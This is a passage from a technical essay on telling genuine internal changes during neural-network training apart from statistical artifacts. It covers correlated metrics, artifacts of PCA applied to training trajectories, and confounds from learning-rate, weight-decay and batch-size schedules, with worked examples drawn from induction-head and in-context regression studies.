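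1. For each metric, take the change from each checkpoint to the next. The values themselves won't do, because any two curves that improve throughout training are strongly correlated, whether or not they have anything to do with each other.
2. Subtract a smooth trend from these changes, since most metrics move fast early and slowly later.
3. Leave out the window under test. Otherwise the joint jump itself raises the correlations and counts against its own significance.
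4. Calculate the correlation *r* between every pair of metrics, and combine them.

A common way to combine them, for *k* metrics, is

effective number = *k*² / (sum of *r*² over all *k*² ordered pairs)

where each metric's pairing with itself counts as 1. If every two different metrics have the same correlation *r*, this becomes *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²). For three metrics and the 20% window fixed in advance, the results are:

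| Correlation between each pair | Effective number | Approximate chance of coincidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The last column is 0.2 raised to the effective number. It is exact only at the two ends and a rule of thumb in between, because correlation doesn't fully determine how often two curves jump at the same time.

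Noise makes the estimated number of independent metrics too high. Suppose three metrics track the same quantity, but half the variance in each one's changes is independent measurement error. Their correlations will be 0.5, and the formula will give two effective metrics instead of one. Newly trained probes are especially prone to this problem. One remedy is to compute each metric twice, on separate halves of the test data. If the two versions correlate at only 0.5, then 0.5 is also the highest correlation to expect with another equally noisy metric.

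A delay causes a similar error. If one metric always follows another by two checkpoints, their changes at the same checkpoint may look unrelated, so the calculation should also compare the metrics across different checkpoints. Ordinary fluctuations also may not resemble jumps. Two metrics might fluctuate separately for most of training and still always change together when a particular mechanism forms. The effective number is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a measurement.

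Estimating the correlation between metrics also takes many checkpoints. With 200 checkpoints, as in the small induction-head models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07. With the large models' 15 checkpoints it is about 0.28, which is too large to distinguish independent metrics from moderately dependent ones.

### A claim of independence examined

Hong and Hong rely more explicitly than most on the independence of their metrics to argue that the network reorganized. They report that the metrics changed together between epochs 230 and 250 of a 600-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and conclude that this agreement rules out an artifact. They repeated the run with five random seeds and found the same pattern each time. The repeats make it unlikely that the pattern was an accident of one run, but repeating a run does not make its metrics more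 independent of each other.

At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters of text, divided it into words, and labelled each word correct if it occurred in the training text and incorrect otherwise. They counted the correct and incorrect words in each non-overlapping window of 21 words. The dispersion is the variance of these counts divided by their mean. It fell for correct words and rose for incorrect words, which they present as a coordinated reversal.

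Much of that coordination follows from the counting. In every window the two counts add up to 21, so a window with two extra correct words has two fewer incorrect ones, and both counts have the same variance *V*. If *q* is the share of words that are correct, then

dispersion of correct words = *V* / 21*q*

dispersion of incorrect words = *V* / 21(1 − *q*)

The ratio of the second to the first is *q*/(1 − *q*), regardless of how the words are arranged. As long as the counts vary, the two curves must cross when half the words are correct. Any model that went from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones would show a reversal, whether it changed quickly or slowly.

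Hong and Hong describe a further statistic, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as an independent measure. It quantifies how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected of rare events that occur at random. But it comes from the same counts in the same windows. As an illustration, if the correct words fall at random, all four curves depend only on *q*:

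| Share of correct words *q* | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL divergence, correct | KL divergence, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

This reproduces the broad trends in the paper. The divergence rises for correct words and falls toward zero for incorrect ones, while the order of the two dispersions reverses. It also gives a simpler explanation for the narrow distribution of incorrect words early in training. When nearly every word is wrong, nearly every window contains about 21 wrong words, so the distribution is narrow whether or not fragments repeat. Hong and Hong instead attribute the narrowness to repetitive fragments such as "th".

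In the illustration, a steadily rising *q* makes all four curves smooth, whereas the paper reports narrow cusps. Between epochs 230 and 250, the dispersion of correct words briefly returned to about 1 while their KL divergence peaked. A temporary fall in *q* would explain the dispersion but would lower the divergence. Uneven text could also raise the dispersion. If half the windows had 73% correct words and the other half 47%, the dispersion would be about 1 instead of the 0.4 that random placement gives. But the counts would then be closer to a Poisson distribution, so the divergence should again fall.

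Averaging might explain why dispersion is near 1 while divergence is high, because the plotted curves are means over the five seeds. Dispersion could be well above 1 in some seeds and well below it in others, giving a mean near 1, while divergence is high in every seed. The curves for individual seeds would show whether this happened.

The average length of correct words, which jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, is not a function of *q* either, but the scoring may still have contributed to the jump. A word counts as correct only if the whole string matches a known word, which is harder for longer words, so steady improvement on single characters will gradually raise the average. That alone would not make the change abrupt, but greedy sampling could.

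Suppose the model has written "yo" and must choose between a space and "u". Greedy sampling always picks the more probable character, so it writes "yo" every time until "u" becomes slightly more probable than the space, and then it writes "you" every time. That switch removes an incorrect word, adds a correct one and lengthens the average correct word, all at the same checkpoint. Hong and Hong saw "you" rise sharply as "y" and "yo" declined, and they interpret this as fragments consolidating into a word, but a small shift in one probability would produce the same pattern. It is unclear why many words would switch at about the same time, although in repetitive text a few common words may be enough to move the averages.

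The changes are also less closely timed than the claim of synchrony suggests. The paper puts the cusps at epochs 230 to 250 and the peak in the variety of incorrect words near 250, but growth in the variety of correct words speeds up between 250 and 400. It describes epoch 300 as "approaching transition" and then says that epoch 350 corresponds precisely to the cusps. The probability that four independent metrics would all jump by chance in a 20-epoch window fixed in advance is about one in 800,000. For a single effective metric and a band from epoch 230 to 400, it is 0.28, and even that is too low because the authors found the band by looking at the curves.

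Hong and Hong did not measure activations, attention patterns or weights, and they acknowledge that the link between their statistics and changes in the network's representations remains open. An easy next step would be to compute the probability that each checkpoint assigns to "u" after "yo", without sampling. If this probability rises smoothly through epochs 230 to 250, sampling produced the jump in that word. If it rises abruptly, the model's predictions changed suddenly, and measuring attention and activations at the same checkpoints could begin to show why.

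## Principal-component analysis of per-token losses and outputs

The turn in the training path is the hardest to interpret of the four signals in the induction-head study, because ordinary, gradual training also produces paths with turns. Trajectory PCA is still appealing because researchers don't have to decide in advance which tokens matter.

### From loss vectors to a path

Principal-component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of vectors varies most. Olsson and colleagues applied it to per-token losses. For one model, the procedure is:

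1. Take each checkpoint's per-token loss vector, its losses on the same 10,000 tokens from different texts.
2. Stack the vectors as the rows of a table. With 200 checkpoints, the table has 200 rows and 10,000 columns.
3. Centre the table by subtracting each column's average, so that every entry shows how far a token's loss is from its own average.
4. Decompose the table. The first principal component is the list of 10,000 weights, scaled to length 1, that gives the weighted sums of the rows the largest possible variance. The second does the same among all lists at right angles to the first, and so on.
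5. Project each checkpoint by computing its weighted sums, or scores, on the first two components. Plot the two scores as a point, and join the points in training order.

Olsson and colleagues put checkpoints from several models into the same table, so all the models' training paths share one pair of axes. The order of the checkpoints doesn't affect the components and is used only to connect the points into paths.

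Each component is a pattern of change across tokens. If a component had large positive weights on tokens that repeat earlier text and weights close to zero on the rest, a falling score would mean the model was getting better at predicting repeated text. Real components usually spread their weight over thousands of tokens, so a researcher has to go back to the text to find out what they represent. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the direction in which a path turns, upward or downward, has no meaning by itself.

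While the path is straight, the losses on different tokens change in fixed proportions, at least as far as the two plotted components show. When the path turns, those proportions have changed, because the model is now improving on other tokens or getting worse on some. Olsson and colleagues interpret the turn as the main departure from the basic course their transformers follow in training. The turn alone does not show whether a new mechanism caused that departure.

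For a single run, some kind of turn is almost inevitable. Scores on different components are always uncorrelated over the checkpoints, but two quantities that each move in only one direction are always correlated. So if the first score falls throughout training, the second must reverse direction at least once, whatever the network did.

Putting several models in one table loosens this constraint, because the scores then have to be uncorrelated only across the whole pool, not within each run. One model's path can therefore stay straight while another's turns. This makes the straight path of the one-layer models in the induction-head study a useful comparison that separate plots could not have provided.

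### A corner from two smooth decays

Suppose half of the 10,000 tokens depend on something a model learns quickly and half on something it learns slowly. Let the part of the loss that training can remove be e^(−*t*) for each fast token and e^(−*t*/20) for each slow one, with *t* running from 0 to 60. Every token improves smoothly from start to finish. All the loss vectors lie in one plane, because only two different curves are involved, and PCA merely rotates that plane. The two losses therefore give the exact shape of the path:

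| Time *t* | Loss on a fast token | Loss on a slow token | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3° |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.951 | 7° |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.905 | 18° |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.861 | 41° |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.819 | 66° |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.779 | 80° |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.741 | 86° |

An angle of 0° means that only the fast tokens are improving, and 90° means that only the slow ones are. The tangent of the angle is the ratio of the slow tokens' speed to the fast tokens' speed, 0.05 × e^(0.95*t*). The path turns fastest when the two speeds are equal, at *t* = ln 20 / 0.95 ≈ 3.15. Its direction changes by 73° between *t* = 1 and *t* = 5, which is less than 7% of the run. With a checkpoint every five units of time, the path would bend by 75° at a single checkpoint and look like a sharp corner.

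For the same network, the time at which this corner appears depends on the mix of tokens in the test set. With four times as many fast tokens as slow ones, the fast axis becomes twice as long relative to the slow one, and the corner moves to about 3.9.

However, decay at different rates can't explain everything in the induction-head study. If every token's loss decayed exponentially, the average loss would flatten steadily, without a bump, and no token would get harder to predict. But the 2022 models' loss curves had a bump, and their loss on "Potter" rose. Without such evidence, a corner early in training may only show that the model had finished learning the easy things.

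### The parabola of a random walk

A turn can also appear when the path is a random walk, in which each step takes a random direction unrelated to the steps before it. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a path. The paper studies the paths of weights, not losses, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors.

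The result depends on a peculiarity of spaces with many dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Let each step have length 1. The positions after *s* steps and *t* steps have in common only the steps they share, so their dot product is close to the smaller of *s* and *t*. PCA needs only these dot products, and the same table of them therefore produces the same picture for every long walk. For *n* steps, in the limit of many steps and even more dimensions:

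score on component *k* at step *t* ∝ cos(π*kt*/*n*)

share of variance on component *k* = 6 / (π²*k*²)

In a random walk through 10,000 dimensions, the first principal component explains about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together explain 76%, a little less than the paper's rounded figure of 80%. Finding 76% of a training run's variance on two axes is therefore not enough to show that training followed a simple path.

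The first score follows half a cosine wave, falling from start to finish. The second follows a full wave, falling until halfway and then rising again. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second score is a quadratic function of the first, so the path is a parabola with its turning point at step *n*/2. The direction of travel on the plot turns by 127° over the run, and half of that turn happens in the middle fifth. Plots of other pairs of components give more elaborate loops called Lissajous curves, the paths traced by two oscillations at right angles.

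Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked this on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots closely matched the formula. The result also held when the steps were larger in some directions than in others, as long as there were far more available directions than steps.

Training isn't aimless, so a fairer comparison is a random walk with drift, a constant push in one direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk of this kind, the first component lies along the drift and the others behave like a walk without it. The usual plot still turns, because the second component is still a full cosine wave, which reverses halfway. Taken literally, their description would make the second component half a cosine wave, which never reverses. But scores on different components must be uncorrelated, and half a cosine wave has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line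 in time, so the drift component captures nearly all of it.

Drift changes how the variance is divided among the components. If it carries the walk three times as far as the random steps do, the first component's share rises from 61% to about 93% and the second's falls from 15% to about 3%, but the turn stays at the midpoint. A turn can therefore be spurious even when the first component dominates.

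Under PCA, the training path of a real network can look much like a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. They randomly projected its weights into 30,000 dimensions and ran PCA separately on the first, middle and last 1,500 steps. The path from the middle steps was almost the parabola of a random walk, but its edges turned slightly outward, as they do when a full cosine wave is plotted against a straight line. This shape fits a random walk with drift. The turn in the middle of the path can hardly mark an event, since the researchers chose where the excerpt began and ended. The resemblance to a random walk weakened later in training.

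Updates tend to shrink over a training run, which makes the second component's score reverse earlier. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the full training paths of ResNet-50 and a simpler linear model resembled a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. If the steps shrink tenfold over the run, the score reverses about 26% of the way through instead of halfway. An early reversal alone therefore doesn't rule out a random walk.

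### Smooth curves and staggered drops

Per-token losses may not behave like a random walk with thousands of independent directions, since a few broad improvements can move most of them together. PCA could still produce wave-like components from them, because this artifact doesn't require randomness. In *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that it also arises from data that are merely smooth, or from copies of one signal shifted in time.

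Dyer and Kording (2023) explain the result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary for neuroscientists. A smooth signal has most of its variance in slow fluctuations. PCA ranks components by variance, so slow waves come first, whatever produced the signal. PCA of natural images also gives waves, because images are smooth across space. Plots of one high-variance component against another will therefore often have shapes that seem meaningful. Dyer and Kording illustrate the ambiguity of PCA results with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

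Time shifts matter for training because tokens that depend on the same skill need not improve at exactly the same step. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the equivalent problem for brain recordings. When neurons share one response curve *z*(*t*) but each responds slightly early or late, by a shift τ, then

*z*(*t* + τ) ≈ *z*(*t*) + τ*z*′(*t*)

One curve has become two, the original and its rate of change, and PCA reports an extra component that corresponds to no second process.

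The same arithmetic gives a turn when applied to losses. Suppose every token's loss falls from 1 to 0 along the same S-shaped logistic curve, with small differences in timing. The rate of change of a logistic curve is proportional to *z*(1 − *z*), so the path is again a parabola, and it turns when the typical token's loss is halfway down. In this case the turn marks the middle of a real, shared drop in loss. But the turn has the same shape whether the drop takes 100 steps or 100,000, so it isn't evidence that the drop was sudden.

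### Paths traced by a model's outputs

Trajectory PCA works the same way on functional-output vectors, which contain the model's predictions instead of their losses. A model that guesses 1 too high has the same squared error as one that guesses 1 too low, so their loss vectors are identical but their output vectors differ. Output vectors can also be computed without knowing the correct answers.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this version of the analysis to study networks that approach one solution and then leave it for another. Their transformers had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Each input was a sequence of 16 examples, each pairing a list *x* of eight numbers with a value *y*, where *y* was a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus noise with variance 0.125. The eight weights, called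 a task, were the same throughout a sequence but hidden from the model, which had to predict each *y* from its *x* and the earlier examples.

Carroll and colleagues drew the tasks for each training run from a fixed set of *M*, with *M* ranging from 1 to 32,768, and added a run with unlimited tasks. Two ideal ways of solving the problem are known:

- **Weighing the known tasks.** The predictor, which the paper calls dMMSE, has all *M* training tasks memorized. It averages them, giving each one a weight of exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. With σ² at 0.125, a task whose total error is larger by 1 gets only 1.8% as much weight. This is the best possible method when the tasks come from the set of *M*.
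- **Ridge regression.** The predictor estimates the weights from the examples alone, using least squares with a penalty that keeps the estimate small: (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*. It ignores which tasks appeared in training, so it also works on new ones. It is the best method when there is no limit on the number of tasks.

The two methods give increasingly similar predictions as *M* grows, and they differ most early in a sequence, when the model has seen few examples.

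To compare the runs, Carroll and colleagues took 512 sequences generated by one task that belonged to every training set. Each checkpoint made 16 predictions per sequence, which gave it a vector of 8,192 numbers. With 24 runs of 2,203 checkpoints each, the full table had almost 53,000 rows. The team ran PCA on the whole table, a procedure they call joint trajectory PCA. They then computed the predictions of the two ideal methods on the same sequences and projected those onto the same axes. The ideal predictions were not used to choose the axes.

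The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. Two axes would capture only about 7% for 24 unrelated random walks from a common starting point, so the runs evidently shared some directions of change. Comparing 27.5% with the 76% for a single random walk would be misleading, because the analysis combined 24 runs. The plot omits most of the variation, so two points that look close on it could be far apart in the full space. Carroll and colleagues therefore also measured distances to the ideal predictors using all 8,192 outputs.

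For small *M*, the path went directly to the point for dMMSE. For *M* of 362 or more, it went to ridge and stayed there. For intermediate *M*, the path bent toward ridge before turning toward dMMSE, and the bend grew with *M*. Runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two solutions. All the networks started from identical weights, so differences in their starting points can't explain why only some paths bent.

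Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the parabola problem in an appendix, where they warn that turning points in such plots are not necessarily meaningful and should have independent support. They say they interpret the bend as meaningful only because it agrees with the out-of-distribution loss, the error on sequences generated by new tasks. For *M* from 16 to 128, this loss fell toward the level of ridge regression, then rose as the model specialized in its training tasks. It reached its minimum at step 2,570 of 150,000 for 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for 128. The turning points of the second component came at the same times.

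This is good support, because an ordinary loss curve involves no rotation of axes. If a model's error on new tasks falls and then rises, the way it predicts must have changed direction. The two measurements also use different sequences. They aren't fully independent, since both come from the model's predictions, but they don't need to be, because the artifact that could distort the PCA plot can't affect the loss.

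The weights of the second component also support this interpretation, since they were larger on predictions from early in each sequence, where ridge regression and dMMSE disagree most. The first component mainly followed the loss on the test sequences, so Carroll and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how far a run has developed. That fits how PCA generally behaves on slowly changing data, and explains why the first component alone would have revealed little about which solution the network was approaching.

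They also offer an explanation of the bend that doesn't rely on PCA. In Bayesian statistics, the preference between two solutions after *n* samples depends approximately on

cost = *n* × loss + λ × log *n*

where λ, the local learning coefficient, measures a solution's complexity as a kind of effective number of parameters. A simple solution with a slightly higher loss wins while *n* is small, and a complex, more accurate one wins later. If the losses differ by 0.01 and the complexities by 20, for example, the preference switches at about 20,000 samples. Networks don't train by Bayesian inference, so Carroll and colleagues use the formula only as a qualitative guide.

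The guide predicts a bend when dMMSE is more accurate than ridge but also more complex. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of λ for networks that had settled on dMMSE rose with *M*, and passed the value for ridge at about the *M* where bends began to appear. The fit is incomplete because the estimates unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, and because networks trained on many tasks never left ridge, although the formula implies that they always should eventually. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including limited capacity and too little training, but don't choose between them.

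The bend shows that a network's predictions came close to those of ridge regression and later moved away. None of this evidence identifies the internal mechanism. Carroll and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly behavioural, and say it is unclear whether the transformers follow either ideal method on all inputs.

### Checking whether a turn is real

Several inexpensive checks separate a turn caused by a sudden change from one that PCA or gradual learning would produce anyway. A few of them give different results for the simplest explanations:

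| Check | Smooth decay at two rates | Random walk with equal steps | Abrupt change of mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first half of the run | Corner stays at the same step | Turn moves from 50% to 25% of the original run | Turn stays at the same step |
| Space the checkpoints logarithmically | Corner stays at the same step | Turn moves to about 22% of the run | Turn stays at the same step |
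| Measure speed along the path | Speed falls steadily | Speed is constant | Speed peaks near the turn |

**Truncating the run.** The test in the first row applies only if any real change happened in the first half of the run. A random walk looks the same at every scale, so its turn moves to the middle of whatever portion the researcher keeps. The test should track the bend in the path rather than the extreme value of the second score, because PCA chooses new axes for each truncated run. In the example with fast and slow tokens, cutting the run from 60 units to 10 moves the extreme value from about *t* = 5.0 to *t* = 2.4, while the corner stays at 3.15. Truncation can therefore expose a random walk, but a corner produced by smooth decay stays in place and passes the test.

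PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so the choice of checkpoints affects the axes. Evenly spaced checkpoints give most of the weight to the long, slow part of training, while logarithmic spacing gives more to the start. The 22% in the table is for spacing from step 1 to step 150,000. Carroll and colleagues combined both kinds of spacing, then tried each alone. Logarithmic spacing gave paths similar to the combination, but even spacing gave noticeably different ones. This weakens any argument based on the exact shape of their curves, though the agreement with the out-of-distribution loss doesn't depend on that shape. The number of test sequences mattered much less, as the curves from 16 sequences already resembled those from 512.

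Speed is the distance between successive vectors of losses or outputs, divided by the number of training steps between them. It should be calculated from all 10,000 losses, or all the outputs, because a walk of constant speed can appear to accelerate in the two plotted components. Random jitter inflates the measured speed when checkpoints are close together. Researchers can estimate how much of the movement is jitter by doubling the spacing between checkpoints. The distance doubles if the movement is steady but grows by a factor of only 1.41 if it is random. Researchers can also use the full vectors to check a suspected turn directly, by comparing the direction of travel before and after it. In a random walk, successive stretches are nearly perpendicular wherever the walk is divided, so the suspected turning point would not stand out.

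**Projecting reference solutions.** The two ideal predictors made Carroll and colleagues' plot interpretable, which its axes alone did not. Language models have no known ideal solution, but simpler predictors can serve as reference points. For example, a table that predicts each token only from the previous one has a loss on each of the 10,000 test tokens, so its loss vector can be projected onto the same plot. If a model's training path approaches this point and then turns away, the model has probably begun to use more of the context. Distances in the full space should confirm that the path did come close to the point.

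**Comparing with simulated paths.** A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about PCA of random walks, suggests shuffling the data to break its correlations and running PCA again to see what variances arise by chance. Shuffling whole checkpoints leaves the components unchanged, but shuffling each token's losses separately destroys the path's smoothness as well as the correlations, so even a random walk would look significant by comparison.

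A simulated walk is a better standard if it resembles training in the respects that affect the turn. It should take random steps, with the same number of checkpoints, overall drift, sequence of step lengths, and correlations between tokens as the real run. A plain random walk may be the wrong comparison because, as *The purposeful drunkard* points out, momentum and changing step sizes produce plots with other shapes. After a thousand simulations, the researcher can see how often chance produces a turn as sharp as the real one at a similar point in training.

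Comparing the path with random walks doesn't test whether its corner arises because the model learns some tokens faster than others, so that needs a separate simulation. One way is to fit a smooth, steadily flattening curve to each token's loss and run PCA on the fitted curves. If they produce the same corner, the corner in the original path is not evidence of a sudden change.

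## Common causes that make metrics jump together

A real turn in the training path can happen without a new mechanism. If a scheduled change in the learning rate bends every curve at the same step, the learning rate is the common cause, and none of the changes in the curves caused another. Changes in weight decay, batch size or training data can also bend many curves at once, as can sudden instabilities. The common cause can also be inside the network, if several steep curves depend on one quantity that grows smoothly.

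### How the learning rate moves every metric

A simple model shows why lowering the learning rate affects so much at once. Take one direction in the space of weights and suppose that the loss along it is a bowl, *sx*²/2, where *x* is the distance from the bottom and *s* is the curvature. Each step moves the weights toward the bottom, plus some noise, because a batch is only a sample of the data. The weights never settle. They jitter around the bottom, which adds to the average loss. If the learning rate η is well below 1/*s*, the addition is about

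extra loss ≈ ησ² / 4*B*

where σ² is the variance of the noise from a single example and *B* is the number of examples in a batch. Every direction adds a term like this. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes about nine-tenths of the extra loss from all of them, so the loss can fall on many kinds of token at about the same time without the network having learned anything new.

The learning rate also limits how steep the bowl can be. Without the noise, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − η*s*, so the weights approach the bottom only if *s* is below 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. Warmup raises η, which pushes the weights out of steep regions, while decay lets them enter steeper ones. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, caution that nobody has proved that language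 models follow this rule, since these models train on noisy batches with optimizers that already adjust for curvature. However, they cite several studies in which the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rose when the learning rate fell.

Warmup also distorts metrics plotted against step number. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero, the first half of warmup accounts for only a quarter of the learning rate summed over warmup. A process that advances in proportion to the learning rate will seem to accelerate until warmup ends and then continue at a constant pace. Researchers can check for this by plotting each metric against the cumulative learning rate instead, which should remove any bend caused only by warmup.

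Metrics of how fast a network is changing are especially sensitive to the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model and measured how far its activations rotated away from the original model's during each of the first 100 updates. The rotation was roughly proportional to the learning rate. Any two metrics of this kind will therefore rise and fall together with the learning rate schedule.

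In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that shifts in internal representations roughly followed the learning rate over whole training runs, with a peak near step 2,000, where warmup ended. They added 45 runs to the Pythia family of language models, which gave them ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the shifts by training probes on successive checkpoints and comparing the directions the probes used. Checkpoint spacing may have contributed to the pattern, because a longer gap gives the representations more time to shift. The gap between saved checkpoints doubles repeatedly up to step 512 and then settles at 1,000 steps.

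Several other metrics began to change at around step 1,000 in these runs, including benchmark accuracy and the scores of probes for grammar and meaning. In the original Pythia models, attention sinks, activation norms and entropy changed together at about the same step. The learning rate was still rising during all of these changes. That doesn't show that warmup caused them, but it makes their shared timing weaker evidence of internal reorganization than it would be if the training settings had been constant.

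### A joint jump that followed the schedule

The clearest documented case involves quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Rounding the weights makes predictions slightly worse, and the quantization error is the proportional increase in loss. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured this error in hundreds of checkpoints from public models, including SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. SmolLM3's learning rate stayed at 0.0002 until about 10 trillion tokens and then declined. After a rapid rise early in training, the quantization error hardly changed while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, the unquantized model's loss dropped and the quantization error rose much more than at any earlier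 point.

Earlier studies found that quantization error grows as models train on more data, and concluded that the amount of data was responsible. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this by training a model of 160 million parameters at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. They started branches at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate in each. Every time, the loss fell and the quantization error spiked, so the timing of the joint jump depended on when the researchers lowered the learning rate. The final errors were similar, even though the longest run used several times as much data as the shortest.

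Branching is a particularly good test because the branch and the main run share weights and history up to the split, so a reorganization that was about to happen anyway should appear in both. If the metrics jump in the branch but not in the main run at the same token count, the change in settings caused the jump.

Sharpness may explain why one metric improved while the other got worse. Rounding moves the weights a small distance *d*, which raises the loss by about *sd*²/2 in a direction with curvature *s*. If the curvature triples as the learning rate falls, the same rounding raises the loss three times as much, even though the unrounded model has improved. Rofin and colleagues use sharpness to explain a different finding, that models trained for longer forget more of their general abilities during fine-tuning. People first attributed both findings to the amount of data.

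The public models alone could not have settled the question. In OLMo2, another family that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined, quantization error also rose sharply during a short, steep decay in learning rate at the end of training. But the developers switched to a new mixture of high-quality data for the same phase, so either change could have caused the rise. The learning rate also isn't the only influence on quantization error. In SmolLM3, later training on reasoning data greatly increased the error, and training on longer contexts reduced it.

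### Weight decay, batch size and data

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so reducing it lets the weights grow. Most modern networks rescale their activations between layers, so a step of a given length changes their outputs less when the weights are large. Reducing weight decay therefore works partly like lowering the learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested this relationship with runs whose learning rates followed different schedules, some rising and some falling. The weights in each run grew or shrank to compensate, so that the effective learning rate, which accounts for weight size, was the same in all of them. For models with 1 billion parameters, the loss curves differed from the reference run by only 0.002 on average.

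The effective learning rate can change even when the learning rate is constant, so researchers checking a joint jump against the schedule should also plot the size of the weights. Because weights take time to grow, a cut in weight decay should cause a small bend in many curves, starting at the same step in every model on that schedule.

In the formula for the extra loss, doubling the batch size *B* has the same effect as halving η. How much this matters depends on the stage of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes an early phase in which the weights move from sharp regions to flat ones and a late phase in which noise governs progress, and recommends increasing the batch size late in training. Doubling the batch size also doubles the number of tokens per step, so curves plotted against steps may steepen simply because the model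 trains on more text between one point and the next. Plotting against tokens removes this effect, but the larger batch still reduces noise.

A new data mixture changes what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. If developers add computer code, for instance, losses on code will fall quickly while losses on other text may stall or rise, and probe results and attention statistics will change too. The tokens whose predictions improve most should resemble the new data. Researchers would have to distinguish this pattern from the one a new mechanism produces. A copying mechanism, for example, should improve predictions on repeated text of every kind, whether or not the new data contain it.

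The order of the data can have a similar effect by accident. If a long stretch of duplicated web pages caused a jump, for example, the effect should fade afterwards, and reshuffling the data would move or remove it. Van der Wal and colleagues shuffled the documents differently for each seed, and the metrics still left their starting level near step 1,000, so one odd stretch of data can't be responsible. But all 50 runs used the same batch size and the same shape of learning-rate schedule, so repeating them with new seeds can't rule out either as the cause.

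### Loss spikes

Training sometimes becomes unstable without any scheduled change. The loss spikes, then partly or fully recovers, and other metrics jump with it because the weights have moved far in a short time.

Van der Wal and colleagues found two such cases, both among the ten runs of their 410-million-parameter model. Accuracy dropped suddenly in both runs. The team also summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance, and fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two unstable runs skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one as their accuracy dropped.

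Loss, accuracy and weights therefore all changed together, and the change was not an artifact of scoring. The networks did change internally, but the change looks more like damage than the formation of a new mechanism. The direction of the jump and its absence from the other eight runs help distinguish the two. The trouble may have started before the spike, since the weight statistics of both runs had departed from the usual sequence long before accuracy fell.

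### The schedule behind the induction-head window

The claim by Olsson and colleagues that no scheduled change matches the joint jump does not hold for warmup in the small models, and two other changes also came close to the jump:

| Training tokens | Event | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 billion | Learning-rate warmup | Small |
| About 1 to 3 billion | Joint jump, according to the technical details | Small |
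| After 2.15 billion | Increase in batch size | The two largest full-scale models |
| 2.5 to 5 billion | Joint jump, according to the main text | Small and full-scale |
| About 5 billion | Cut in weight decay | Small |

The later window ends at about the time of the cut in weight decay, so choosing it doesn't solve the problem. If warmup was linear, the learning rate had reached two-thirds of its peak when the earlier window opened, and it kept rising for the first quarter of that window.

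The main text doesn't mention that batch size increased during training in the models with 24 and 40 layers. The increase came after the checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens and before the next one, which is roughly where the jump appears. The four smaller full-scale models showed the jump without such an increase, so larger batches can't explain the jump in every model.

The cut in weight decay is an example of a common cause in these models. It left a slight deviation in the loss curves of all the small models at exactly the same step. Olsson and colleagues also point out a bend at that step in their eigenvalue measure of prefix matching. A researcher who didn't know about the cut might have counted these as two independent signs of an internal event.

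### One-layer models, smeared keys and a second dataset

The one-layer models followed the same schedule as the deeper small models and saw the same examples in the same order, but their metrics did not jump. This suggests that neither the end of warmup nor an odd stretch of data was enough to produce the jump. The one-layer models were not insensitive to the schedule, since their loss did respond to the cut in weight decay.

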